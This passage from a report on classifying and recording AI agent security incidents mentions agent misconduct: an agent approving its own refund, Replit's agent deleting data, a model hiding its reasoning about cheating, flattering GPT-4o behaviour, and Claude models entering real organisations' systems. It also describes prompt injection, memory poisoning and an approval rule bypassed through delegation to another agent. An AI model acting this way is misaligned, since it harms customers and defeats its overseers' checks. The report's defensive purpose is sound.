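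| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents and grows | None |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People rely on the agent too much and approve something harmful | LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its intended function or scope | None for an agent acting unprompted |

OWASP's list describes what could go wrong with a system, so the system's owner can use it before anything has happened. ATLAS is more useful for reconstructing an attack, because its techniques describe what an attacker does. Risks and techniques don't correspond one to one, since a single prompt injection could redirect the retailer's agent (ASI01), make it misuse the payment tool (ASI02) and leave a false note in its memory (ASI06).

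The OWASP list is also much coarser than ATLAS. If an incident involved ASI04, the retailer would know to examine its suppliers, but it wouldn't know whether a tool was malicious when installed or became malicious through an update. ATLAS has a separate technique for the update, AI Supply Chain Rug Pull. However, the OWASP list includes trust between agents, which ATLAS only partly covers, and some failures without an attacker.

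### How well the list fits real records

Kumar and colleagues tested OWASP's list on the 487 records in their registry and found 451 within its scope. Most of the other 36 probably fell outside it because the registry also includes physical machines that act autonomously, whereas the list is about software agents.

All 451 records have at least one code, but this is weak evidence that the codes fit well, because the researchers' method made full coverage likely. They kept the codes a curator had already chosen and added others by rule, according to the mechanism in the record. The broad categories also make it easy to find a code for almost any agent failure.

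People checked these codes less thoroughly than the rest of the record. A second reviewer inspected all the records but could see the existing labels, so the study reports no measure of agreement between coders. Two analysts working independently might choose different codes for the same record, and nobody yet knows how often this would happen. The study keeps codes added by rule separate from those a person assigned.

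OWASP's list can describe incidents without attackers. At least 56 of the 92 failures with no attacker received an OWASP code, even if all 36 excluded records were among those 92. ATLAS has no entry for any of the 92.

A record can have several codes, so the codes' shares don't add up to 100%. If 40% of records had ASI01 and 40% had ASI02, these could be the same records or almost entirely different ones. Kumar and colleagues therefore treat the codes as a summary of coverage, not as a measure of how common or dangerous each risk is.

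### One class for each attack

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, give each attack exactly one class. They reviewed 98 sources and identified 284 distinct attacks on agents. Coders worked independently, and another person settled their disagreements. The class depends on the "decisive causal mechanism", meaning the step that makes the attack work. There are eight:

1. prompt injection and action hijacking
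2. attacks on tools, MCP and the agent's actions
3. poisoning of memory or of the documents an agent retrieves
4. attacks that depend on interaction between agents
5. backdoors that a trigger activates
6. attacks on agents that write code or operate a computer
7. malicious skills and other supply-chain attacks
8. manipulation of goals, tasks or planning.

Rules separate the classes that overlap. An attack involving an agent's memory belongs in the third class only if it couldn't work without poisoning that memory. The presence of several agents isn't enough to put an attack in the fourth class.

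The scheme records other facts separately, including how the malicious content arrived, what activated it, what the attacker wanted and how long the effects lasted. An analyst can therefore change the class without losing the rest of the description. Recording these facts separately also avoids mixing causes with results, which MIT's list of domains does.

Truong-Le and colleagues would put instructions on a web page and instructions in an email in their first class, because both attacks work by getting the agent to treat text as a command. ATLAS distinguishes them by route. Grouping them makes the shared mechanism easier to see, but the retailer can learn from the ATLAS entries which channel to restrict.

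A single class works less well when an attack depends on two weaknesses. In one of MITRE's case studies (AML.CS0067), researchers tested Claude Code Action, an agent that responds to programmers' requests on GitHub. The agent followed instructions they had put in GitHub content and revealed a secret key. It could read the key because one of its tools ran outside the isolation that protected the others. MITRE divides the attack into 11 steps, each with a different technique. Under OWASP's list, ASI01, ASI02 and ASI03 all plausibly apply. Truong-Le and colleagues' rules would require a choice between the first class, because of the injected instructions, and the sixth, because of how the agent ran its tools. Either choice would leave out a weakness that engineers need to fix.

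Exclusive classes are still better for comparing shares, since each attack counts once. Tool and MCP attacks form the largest group among the 284 attacks, although more of the sources discuss prompt injection. These counts reflect what people have published, including research demonstrations as well as incident reports, so they don't show which attacks companies face most often.

The review also found 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to a particular attack, but only 278 in which somebody had tested the safeguard against that attack. A class label can lead the retailer to a recommended defence, but the retailer should check whether anyone has tested it.

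Like ATLAS, the scheme does not cover accidents. Truong-Le and colleagues exclude ordinary model errors, hallucinations and bias, so their scheme would leave out both the mistaken refund and the Replit deletion.

### Choosing a scheme

This table uses the codes that most closely fit each scheme's descriptions. The impostor Postmark tool secretly copied users' emails to its publisher.

| Event | ATLAS | OWASP | Single class |
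|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a complaint gets the agent to pay a refund | Indirect prompt injection, Prompt Infiltration, AI Agent Tool Invocation | ASI01, ASI02 | Prompt injection |
| The text also plants a note that causes a later refund | The same, plus Context Poisoning: Memory | ASI01, ASI02, ASI06 | Memory poisoning |
| The impostor Postmark tool copies emails | AI Supply Chain Rug Pull, AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Implementation | ASI04, ASI02 | Supply chain, or possibly tools |
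| The agent approves its own refund unprompted | Not applicable | ASI10, possibly ASI03 | Excluded |
| The agent misreads an honest complaint | Not applicable | ASI02 at most | Excluded |
| A criminal uses a chatbot to write malware for an ordinary network | Little or nothing, so use ATT&CK | Outside the list | Excluded |

A security team investigating an attack on an AI system should start with ATLAS, because it preserves the steps of the attack. ATT&CK is better when the AI only helped the attacker. An intrusion that passes through ordinary systems and then manipulates an agent needs both, with each step recorded under whichever catalogue describes it more precisely.

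OWASP's list is a good starting point for reviewing an agent's design. After an attack, a company can add one or two OWASP codes to the ATLAS techniques. The security team keeps the full list of 11 techniques, but the retailer's managers may learn more from "the agent had permissions it didn't need".

When an incident had no attacker, an OWASP code should be paired with a taxonomy of causes such as GMF, because ASI10 can show that the agent left its intended scope but not why. If the event is only a wrong answer or a misread letter, forcing it into ASI02 adds little, and a description of the technical failure is enough.

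A scheme that assigns each attack to only one class suits a researcher who wants to compare the number of attacks in each class across a large collection. A company with a dozen incidents gains less from such a scheme because its staff can read them all. Anyone who assigns a single class should also keep the other codes, so that a later reader can find every case that involved memory or credentials, even when the decisive step was something else.

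## What an incident record must contain to be useful for learning

If the furniture retailer files a leak under "indirect prompt injection", another company can find the case. To know what to change in its own systems, that company also needs to know which document carried the instructions, why the agent followed them and which safeguard failed. Public records often lack these details. For 390 of the 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues found nothing in the sources about whether a safeguard had held. They marked the agent's level of tool access as unknown in all 487.

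### Fields for any AI security incident

Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose a 30-field record for AI security incidents. They asked twelve industry experts what a report should contain, then compared the answers with existing databases and model cards, the fact sheets that developers publish about their models.

| Part | Fields |
|---|---|
| Basic details (4) | Incident ID, reporter, organisation, date |
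| AI system (11) | Model type, version and specification; stage of its life cycle; physical or digital setting; intended use and actual use; origin of the data, weights and code; system prompt |
| Incident (9) | Real event or test result; root cause; malicious intent; attack type; target; hardware; who had access to what; security measures; fail-safe measures |
| Consequences (4) | Rules violated; harm; effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability; whether other systems could be affected |
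| Appendix (2) | Links to related incidents, comments |

The field for security measures is among the most useful to outsiders. In one of the proposal's examples, a developer had trained a model to resist one kind of manipulated input, and the attacker used a different kind. A company that relies on the same training can learn that it isn't protected against the second kind. The field that separates real events from test results matters because Bieringer and colleagues count potential compromises as AI security incidents. Without that field, a reader couldn't tell a theft from a researcher's demonstration.

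Thirty fields are a lot to fill in during an incident. Bieringer and colleagues describe the list as an ideal, not a minimum. Reporters may skip any question and can copy much of the second part from a model card. Three of the researchers tested a draft on incidents from existing databases. Their answers were mostly consistent, but they disagreed about harm and about whether an incident could affect other systems. The second disagreement is more worrying for learning, because other companies need that field to judge whether they have to act.

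### What agents add

Bieringer and colleagues concede that their scheme doesn't handle agents. Pustozerova and colleagues address this with a preliminary list of 17 further elements, drawing on 23 experts from universities and industry. Because an agent's failure unfolds over many steps, the record has to follow its whole path, or "trajectory". The main additions are:

- all messages, and the reasoning text the model produced between actions
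- everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory and other data, with the source or version of each item
- the tools it could use, the calls it made, what it sent and what came back
- the identity and permissions behind each call, and any effect on the operating system
- how much the agent could do without a person's approval, by design and during the incident
- who or what started the task, and how it passed from one agent to another
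- which agents took part, and the messages between them.

For autonomy, tools and the arrangement of agents, the list includes both what was possible and what happened. Pustozerova and colleagues compare this with Android apps, which often request more permissions than they use. Suppose the retailer's agent had permission to delete customer records, but during an incident it only read one. A record of what happened would help the retailer find out who saw the data, and a record of what was possible would also lead it to remove the delete permission, which could cause a worse incident later.

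A raw log may still be hard to interpret. It might show that an agent clicked on a certain part of the screen, when the investigator needs to know that it pressed "approve". The list includes the authentication tokens an agent used, because they help trace who did what. A record should identify each token without reproducing it, since anyone who reads the record could otherwise use the token.

The list is based on expert opinion, and Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which elements should be mandatory and how much activity before and after an incident a company needs to log. For most companies, the memory and tool records are a sensible place to start, because nobody can reconstruct them later from the agent's final answer.

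### Three kinds of cause

An investigator with a complete log may still not know what to look for. In aviation and other safety-critical fields, investigators trace an accident back from the last mistake to the conditions that made it likely. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapt this method in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* and sort the causes of agent incidents into three kinds.

| Kind of cause | What it covers | Main evidence |
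|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, the scaffolding | Technical documentation, change logs, logs from each part of the scaffolding |
| Contextual | The task, the tools and the information the agent had on this occasion | The user's request, outside documents, tool versions, tool states and error messages |
| Cognitive | Errors in observing, understanding, deciding or carrying out an action | The model's reasoning text, its responses and its actions |

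System causes persist from one use to the next, so a single cause can produce a whole class of incidents. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company suspected that several changes that had each looked beneficial had combined to cause this. An outside investigator would need the change log just to identify which changes might have contributed.

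Contextual causes can make an agent fail even when the agent itself has no fault. Ezell and colleagues imagine a support agent that normally looks up a customer's orders before giving advice. When the order system limits requests, the agent gives generic advice instead. The order system's error message would show the cause, which retraining the model wouldn't fix.

"Cognitive" here describes errors that people can observe in an agent's behaviour, and doesn't imply that the agent thinks as a person does. Reasoning text is the best evidence for such errors, but it isn't always faithful to the process that produced the action, and training can make it less so. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalised a model for reasoning about how to cheat, and the model learned to hide the behaviour. Investigators therefore have to compare the reasoning text with the tool calls.

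The categories can overlap, and Ezell and colleagues suggest choosing whichever one leads to a repair. In their analysis of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the malicious email was a contextual cause, and the failure of Copilot's filters to stop it was a system cause. But outsiders can't tell from public evidence whether Copilot mistook the attacker's instructions for the user's, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. The first would call for a better way to mark outside text as untrusted, and the second for changes to how the model responds to instructions it has recognised as harmful.

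### A worked record

Suppose a stranger uploads a "returns checklist" through the retailer's supplier portal on a Monday. An employee asks the complaints agent to summarise new supplier documents. Hidden text in the checklist gets the agent to save a note saying that an outside "returns auditor" must receive the customer file whenever there is a delivery dispute.

On Thursday another employee asks the agent to settle such a dispute. The agent checks its notes, opens a file with the names and addresses of 1,200 customers, and asks the company's mail agent to send it to the auditor. The mail agent sends it. On Friday a customer reports a suspicious phone call, and the retailer traces the leak.

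| Field | Entry | Lesson lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Checklist read on Monday, file sent on Thursday, leak found on Friday | Staff would examine only Thursday's documents |
| Versions | The exact model, system prompt and tools in use on both days | Engineers couldn't repeat the incident or rule out a recent update |
| Intended and actual use | Built to settle complaints, also used to summarise suppliers' documents | Nobody would notice that the agent had taken on a riskier job |
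| Status and harm | Real event; 1,200 customers' details reached a stranger | Readers might take the case for a demonstration |
| Attack type | Indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning | Other companies couldn't find the case |
| Security measures | A filter checked incoming emails but not portal uploads | The retailer might buy a better email filter |
| Source of data | An unverified account on the supplier portal | The portal would stay open to strangers |
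| Memory | Note written on Monday and read on Thursday | Staff would delete the checklist and leave the note |
| Tool calls | Customer file opened, then passed on with an outside address | Nobody would know which data had left |
| Permissions | The agent could open the full customer file | The agent would keep access it doesn't need |
| Autonomy | By design, a person approves emails to outsiders; in effect, nobody did | Managers would believe that the approval rule worked |
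| Delegation | The complaints agent asked the mail agent, which used the employee's account | The employee might get the blame |
| Reasoning text | The agent described the note as company policy | Engineers couldn't tell a misunderstanding from a decision to ignore the rules |

All three kinds of cause appear in this record. The poisoned checklist was a contextual cause, and so was the agent's access to 1,200 customers' details when it needed one address. The scaffolding was a system cause because it let text from an outside document become a lasting note, and applied the approval rule to the complaints agent's emails but not to that agent's requests to the mail agent. The cognitive cause was an error of understanding, since the agent treated a stranger's instruction as company policy.

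These are hypotheses until somebody tests them. If the retailer has kept the exact versions, its engineers can rerun Thursday's task on an isolated copy with invented customers and change one thing at a time. A single run proves little because the agent's responses vary. If the agent sends the file out in 14 of 20 runs with the note in memory and in none of 20 without it, the note was very probably a cause.

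The engineers can then require the mail agent to ask for approval, and rerun the test. If every attempt to send the file now waits for a person, the repair is more dependable than teaching the model to recognise false notes, because it works even when the model is fooled. The retailer didn't need the reasoning text to find this repair, but the delegation record made it much easier to find by showing where the approval rule stopped applying.

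### Collecting the evidence during a response

Responders can destroy this evidence while containing the incident. Resetting the agent's memory, for example, would erase both the false note and the record of when the agent saved it. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore recommends making forensic copies before containment. To act quickly and still preserve the evidence, the retailer can revoke the agent's credentials first, then copy its memory and documents, and only then clean the originals.

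CoSAI also recommends logging the time, the identity behind each action, the prompt, the response, the model version, the retrieved documents and the tool calls. A session number should connect these entries across systems. Keeping the original responses is essential because a model may produce different text from the same input. CoSAI's table of log attributes has no separate entry for memory writes or delegation, so a company that runs agents should add both.

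CoSAI advises holding a review within one or two weeks of resolving an incident, without looking for someone to blame. Each improvement needs an owner and a deadline. Recording that the mail agent lacked an approval check does little to prevent another incident if nobody is assigned to add one.

The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, evaluates a company's readiness by how well it can see what an AI system is doing and why ("observability") and how precisely it can limit the damage ("controllability"). A company that can control a system but not observe it may have to shut everything down, because it doesn't know which part is at fault.

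The institute illustrates this with an invented case. A planning agent reads an outside report containing hidden instructions and ships goods at night. The company that developed the AI insists that the model is working normally, the provider blames an unexpected command, and the user has too few records to determine the cause. In the better version, the logs show the command and the system blocks only the unauthorised shipment. The case explains the idea well, but because it is invented, it isn't evidence that the approach works. The better version also depends on a second AI system analysing the logs correctly.

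### From records to tests

Records can also show which kinds of failure a test leaves out. Kumar and colleagues demonstrate this with the InjecAgent benchmark, whose 1,054 cases combine 17 ordinary tools with 62 attacks. In every case, a tool returns text containing an attacker's instruction.

The Agent Incident Registry sorts its records by twelve "attack surfaces", the kinds of system or component involved. InjecAgent covers three, with 434 cases resembling enterprise assistants, 434 resembling browser agents and 186 resembling coding agents. The other nine include memory stores, multi-agent systems and servers that supply tools to agents. The retailer's leak depended on a false memory and a second agent, so passing InjecAgent would not have shown that the retailer was safe from the leak.

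The figure of three depends on Kumar and colleagues' judgement about how to assign surfaces. InjecAgent runs all its cases in one generic test program, so they assigned surfaces by what the tools resemble in real products. Counting the test program would have added "agent framework" as a fourth surface. They also work for a company that sells agent-security products, which gives them an interest in finding gaps. The more important gap, the lack of any test without an attacker, doesn't depend on how surfaces are assigned. Somebody suffered real harm in 87 of the registry's 92 failures without an attacker.

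Engineers could turn the Replit deletion into a test by giving a coding agent a copy of a database, telling it not to change anything, and letting an ordinary task go wrong. The agent passes if the data is intact at the end. Kumar and colleagues suggest varying the workload, the stored data, the agent's permissions and the way it recovers from errors. The number of incident records shouldn't determine which tests come first, because it partly reflects which failures people choose to publish.

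### What keeps records incomplete

Privacy is the most immediate obstacle. A complete log of the retailer's leak would include the customer file, so anyone who received the log would also receive the leaked data. Ezell and colleagues recommend putting redacted logs in the report and keeping the full version for investigators who need it.

Pustozerova and colleagues would go further, suggesting that standard reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough for several incidents to share each one, so that nobody can identify a company from a rare combination. This protects people better, but it could hide the most useful fact in the retailer's case, which is that an approval rule didn't apply when one agent passed work to another. Broad categories are reasonable for a public database if other security teams can see a fuller account under restrictions.

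Trade secrets cause a similar conflict. Reproducing an incident exactly may require the model's weights, which few developers would hand over. Bieringer and colleagues propose citing the exact version without sharing the model, or using an intermediary that both sides trust. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that reporting duties could even attract attacks, because someone might attack a company to force it to disclose confidential information in its report.

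Companies that fear exposure may report less. European aviation rules, which provide for both mandatory and voluntary reporting, address this by removing identifying details and not punishing people for what they report. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest a similar approach for the AI Act.

A record can also spread the attack it describes. The hidden text in the checklist would give other criminals a working example, so the public version should explain the method but leave out the wording. If the company uses an AI tool to help analyse the record, the tool might follow the instructions in that text, which is one reason to run such tools in isolation, as CoSAI recommends. A compromised agent might also alter its own logs, so the company should store them where the agent can't change them.

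The hardest gap to repair is a deleted log. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers the option of having nothing stored by default. Such policies protect privacy and save money, but if the retailer's agent had saved the false note in January and acted on it in April, a log kept for only 30 days would no longer show where the note came from.

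Ezell and colleagues recommend longer retention for riskier uses, such as agents that can make purchases from a user's account. A smaller addition is for the company to keep a short log of each memory, with its source and date, for as long as the agent keeps the memory.

### Reporting duties in the European Union

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. As adopted in 2024, Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

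- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a vulnerability such as EchoLeak falls outside the duty unless it leads to one of these results, because the duty depends on harm. The retailer's leak might qualify as a breach of fundamental rights, but an agent that settles furniture complaints is unlikely to be a high-risk system. The retailer would instead have to check the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which has its own deadlines for reporting leaks of personal data.

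Article 73 applies from August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus have postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The new dates are December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and August 2028 for the products in Annex I, such as machinery.

The Act's logging rules are in the same chapter as the postponed requirements, so a provider might have to explain a serious incident before the Act obliges it to keep the logs that would help. How much Article 73 can require in the meantime is also debatable, since it covers only high-risk systems and most of the rules for those systems don't yet apply. A provider that expects to fall under the rules would be wise to start logging now.

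Even when the logging rules apply, they may not be enough for agents. They require companies to keep logs for at least six months, but don't specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises an agent gradually could go unnoticed for longer than six months.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty under Article 55(1)(c). They report to the European Commission's AI Office rather than through Article 73. Commitment 9 of the EU's July 2025 general-purpose AI code of practice explains how to meet this duty. Providers covered by Article 73 that build a system on their own general-purpose model also report to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

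Pustozerova and colleagues say that Commitment 9 of the code gives more practical detail on incident reporting than any other EU instrument. They note that the code takes into account that companies can't reconstruct everything after an incident. Under its third draft, companies were to report the chain of events and a root cause analysis, but Ezell and colleagues objected that the EU had not explained how to do this analysis or what evidence to use.

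### Whether sharing prevents repeats

Companies can also share records voluntarily, for example through the AI Incident Sharing initiative that MITRE announced in 2024. Bieringer and colleagues consider the initiative suitable but want reports to include more detail about a system's intended purpose, suppliers and existing security measures. Pustozerova and colleagues add that the initiative covers AI systems in general and not the specific features of agents. The retailer could submit its case there, but it should attach the memory and delegation records even if the form doesn't require them.

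CoSAI also recommends submitting cases to MITRE ATLAS and using STIX 2.1, a standard format for exchanging threat information between security software. It acknowledges that companies often don't share cases because removing personal data takes extra work.

The case for sharing AI incidents rests more on reasoning and experience in other fields than on measured results. CoSAI states that timely, well-structured information lets defenders prevent similar attacks, but gives no data. Bieringer and colleagues cite aviation, where casualties fell as investigators studied incidents. None of the papers by Bieringer, Ezell, Pustozerova and their colleagues measures whether AI incidents recur less often after companies share them.

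EchoLeak worked against Copilot even though its general method was already public, because Copilot's design still combined private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. This suggests that an incident record helps most when the people who receive it can change the system's design. One case can't show that sharing records fails, and nobody knows how many attacks the earlier reports prevented.

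To test whether detailed incident records help companies more than labels alone, a study could give detailed records to some companies and only labels to similar ones, then have testers look for the same weaknesses in both groups. This would be better than counting reports before and after a sharing programme begins, because a programme that works well may also encourage companies to report more.

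## How to read incident counts from public indices

Most people see counts of AI incidents rather than detailed records. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. These counts depend on what the compilers treated as one incident, where they looked and who was willing to publish, so they can move in the opposite direction to the danger AI systems pose.

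### What five indices count

Kumar and colleagues compare the Agent Incident Registry, which they built, with four older indices. This table combines their comparison with the methods and totals that the other indices' operators and users published.

| Index | Counting unit | Source | Who classifies | Do hazards count? | Latest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An incident, often with several reports | Public reports, mostly from the press | Human editors | Near misses count as incidents, and editors keep other potential harms apart as "issues" | Over 750 in early 2025, probably over 1,100 a year later |
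| OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | A cluster of news articles about one event | International news outlets | Language models | Yes, under their own label | 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, without hazards |
| AIAAIC | An incident or a controversy | Public sources | Human curators | Controversies count | At least 1,060 in 2025 |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | An incident from the AI Incident Database | The AI Incident Database | A language model | As in the AI Incident Database | Follows the AI Incident Database |
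| Agent Incident Registry | An event, campaign, advisory or vulnerability | 17 kinds of public source | One curator, then a second reviewer | Yes, including demonstrations | 487 by 5 September 2026 |

The estimate of 1,100 is the earlier total plus Stanford's figure for 2025. The AIAAIC figure is the number of incidents that *What Comes After Harm?* coded, so the AIAAIC repository may hold more.

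The MIT tracker's incidents come from the AI Incident Database, so a rise in both is one piece of evidence and not two. The OECD's monitor collects its own entries, almost entirely by machine. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process:

1. A news service, Event Registry, goes through more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these groups a day concern AI.
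2. A small language model removes groups that seem to involve neither an incident nor a hazard. A larger model classifies the rest from a summary.
3. The models classify the individual articles too. If two of three articles point to a hazard, an event that began as an incident becomes a hazard.
4. Another model compares the event with the ten most similar ones in the monitor and decides whether to merge them.

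The OECD's monitor collects articles on an event for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event, so a crash in March and a court ruling on it in September could produce two entries. The same OECD page gives the monitor's output as about 10 entries a day in one place and about 30 in another, or roughly 3,650 and 10,950 a year.

### Where the figure of 362 comes from

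Stanford HAI took its yearly figures from the AI Incident Database. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) republishes an earlier edition of the same series. An article that cites all three therefore relies on one dataset, even though it may appear to have three independent sources.

The count rose 55%, from 233 to 362. Stanford HAI notes that the database's editors keep adding incidents to past years, so the current total for 2025 may differ from the published one. If a journalist uncovers a December 2025 case the following June, for example, the 2025 total goes up after the report has come out. A fair comparison therefore needs both years counted after the same delay.

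The database also leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases, as Stanford HAI acknowledges. It is small enough that a few energetic volunteers could noticeably change its incident count. When Paeth and colleagues reviewed it, its reports had come from 96 named submitters and an unstated number of others.

The OECD's monitor gives much larger numbers. Stanford HAI reports a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and an average of 326 a month over six months. That average adds up to about 1,960 incidents, over five times as many as the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. The monitor's automated search and wider range of languages are likely reasons for the gap. Stanford's chart leaves out hazards, so they don't explain it.

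Stanford HAI points out that both sources show a sharp increase. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, since both depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover. The OECD also switched to language models to classify incidents in November 2024 and was still relabelling its older entries when it described the method, so part of any rise across that date could come from the new classifier.

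In a survey in the same Stanford report, by contrast, the share of organisations that reported an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. The remaining 28% in 2024 and 21% in 2025 gave other answers, which may include six or more incidents, so the average number of incidents didn't necessarily rise.

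Unlike the database, the survey has a denominator, but it covers only incidents that business leaders noticed and remembered, and it had no respondents in China. It would also miss harm to people outside organisations, such as a pensioner deceived by a fraudster's deepfake. The flat 8% therefore doesn't disprove the rise in the database, but it does show that a 55% rise in recorded incidents need not mean that 55% more organisations had one.

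### What the editors find hard to count

Human editors don't have a simple rule for what counts as a single incident. Paeth and colleagues, who include editors of the AI Incident Database, describe several kinds of case that their method handles badly.

One entry can cover repeated harm. Incident 711, for example, covers a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Reports like this often group crashes without giving enough detail to separate them. A tunnel pile-up that involved a Tesla, however, has its own number. A fatal crash can therefore be its own entry or a small part of one, depending on how much the reporter wrote about it.

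The editors proposed the term "variant" for an event with the same cause, a similar harm and the same system as a known incident. If the furniture retailer's chatbot shows strangers' addresses to 40 customers, this could be one incident with 39 variants, while someone counting privacy breaches would count 40.

Long-running harms are just as hard to count. The Dutch benefits scandal is listed as one incident, although the editors see a case for listing the harm to each family separately, which could add thousands of entries. Disinformation campaigns raise the same problem. An entire Russian campaign in Latin America is listed as one incident, while a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, has its own entry because there was enough reporting on it.

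Some harm is so diffuse that nobody can identify a particular victim. In Incident 348, YouTube reportedly recommended more content about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. The editors count each such case as one incident, the same as a case in which someone died.

Finally, often nobody, including the company that ran the AI system, can establish whether a person would have been harmed without it. The database therefore defines an incident as an "alleged" harm or near harm. Its 362 entries for 2025 are allegations that met an editorial standard, and some may be wrong.

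### What can raise a count

The number of entries in an index is roughly the product of four quantities:

entries = uses × incidents per use × share that becomes public × share that the index finds and accepts

A count can rise because any of these has grown, and the last can grow in two ways.

| What changed | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| More use | The retailer puts its chatbot in ten more countries | Find the number of conversations |
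| More harm per use | An update makes the chatbot reveal addresses more often | Compare errors in the same number of conversations |
| More reporting | A new law obliges companies to disclose incidents | Look for new duties or a burst of publicity |
| Wider criteria | An index starts to include hazards | Compare the definitions used in each year |
| Better search | An index adds sources in other languages | Run the new search on the old period |

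If use grew by 25% and journalists covered a 24% larger share of incidents, the count would rise by 55% (1.25 × 1.24 = 1.55), even though each use was as safe as before. If use doubled and journalists covered the same share of incidents as before, a 55% rise would mean that incidents per use had fallen by 22%. Growth in use still matters, because twice as many conversations at the same error rate harm twice as many people. But a company needs the number of incidents per use to know whether its safeguards work.

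Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 illustrate how reporting and search affect incident counts. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Two days later Anthropic began reviewing its own tests, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found three incidents in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

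In August Anthropic found that its search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It disclosed this incident in a later assessment of the models' behavior. The public total rose from none to four because of repeated searches. A plot of these incidents by disclosure date would appear to show a sudden outbreak in the second half of 2026.

A rising incident count does not necessarily mean that attacks are increasing. Pustozerova and colleagues write that attackers increasingly target AI agents, and that a growing number of AI incidents reflects this. They may well be right about the attacks, but the total in their graph comes from the OECD's monitor, which includes hazards and accidents and depends on news coverage. Their separate lines for agents and for security incidents are better evidence, though these also depend on what gets published. The same paper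 notes that researchers have documented relatively few real attacks of the kinds specific to AI, and that attackers mostly prefer phishing and stolen passwords.

*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the entries in the OECD's incident monitor into 14 themes and describes each theme's share of the coverage as increasing, intermittent or declining. A declining share doesn't necessarily mean fewer cases. If privacy cases go from 20 in 100 entries to 30 in 300, their number rises by half but their share falls from 20% to 10%.

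### How often the Registry's records involve real harm

Readers can use the Agent Incident Registry to see how the make-up of a collection affects its figures, because Kumar and colleagues recorded how each event became public. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures and court records, and found 602 candidates, which left 487 records after they merged 115 duplicates.

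Every record has a source that the researchers could retrieve and a quotation that supports it. They set aside 52 leads that failed this test. Thirty of the records rest on secondary reporting. A quotation shows that a source made a claim but doesn't prove the claim.

The cautions about the Registry's OWASP codes also apply here. The second reviewer could see the first curator's labels, and the researchers work for a security vendor, which could benefit if agents look dangerous. They disclose this, and they warn readers not to treat their figures as measures of risk, even though that reading could help the vendor.

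For each record, they noted whether a real party had suffered a real consequence.

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild: somebody observed an attack or an attempt | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure: no attacker triggered it | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure: somebody reported a vulnerability or a specific threat | 199 | 2 | 1% |
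| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

Of recorded agent incidents, 38% caused harm, but that figure mostly reflects how many researchers were publishing. When people report a flaw before anyone exploits it, there is no victim to describe, so their reports are nearly always recorded as harmless, which lowers the percentage.

Suppose researchers had published twice as many disclosures and demonstrations, with the same small share involving harm. The last two groups would grow from 285 records to 570, and their harmful cases from 5 to 10. Of the new total of 772 records, 189 (24.5%) would involve harm. That share would be more than 13 points lower, even though agents were no safer. If researchers had published half as many, the share would have been about 53%.

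A single publisher can have a large effect on the share of records that involve harm. Kumar and colleagues look separately at 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of these (24%) involved harm. The security blog Embrace The Red was the main source for 75 of the 336, none of which involved harm. The share rises to 31% if that blog's records are excluded, and to 40% if those from the ten largest sources are excluded.

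Each record counts once, however many people the incident affected. One record covers 11,908 working credentials that researchers found exposed. Another apparently covers the poisoned OpenClaw skill that a researcher published as a warning. That case can reasonably be classified as either an exercise or realized harm. MITRE lists it as an exercise, while the Registry counts it as realized harm because the researcher's code ran on 16 people's machines without their consent.

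### Why autonomy looks more dangerous than the data can show

Among the same 336 records, harm seems to rise steeply with autonomy. Kumar and colleagues use four levels:

- An assistant acts during a conversation that a user started, as Microsoft 365 Copilot did in EchoLeak.
- An approval-gated copilot asks before it does anything consequential.
- A semi-autonomous system takes several steps within a task that somebody gave it, as Replit's agent did.
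- A fully autonomous system runs without a person checking its actions. One early example is a bot that chose and published posts by itself.

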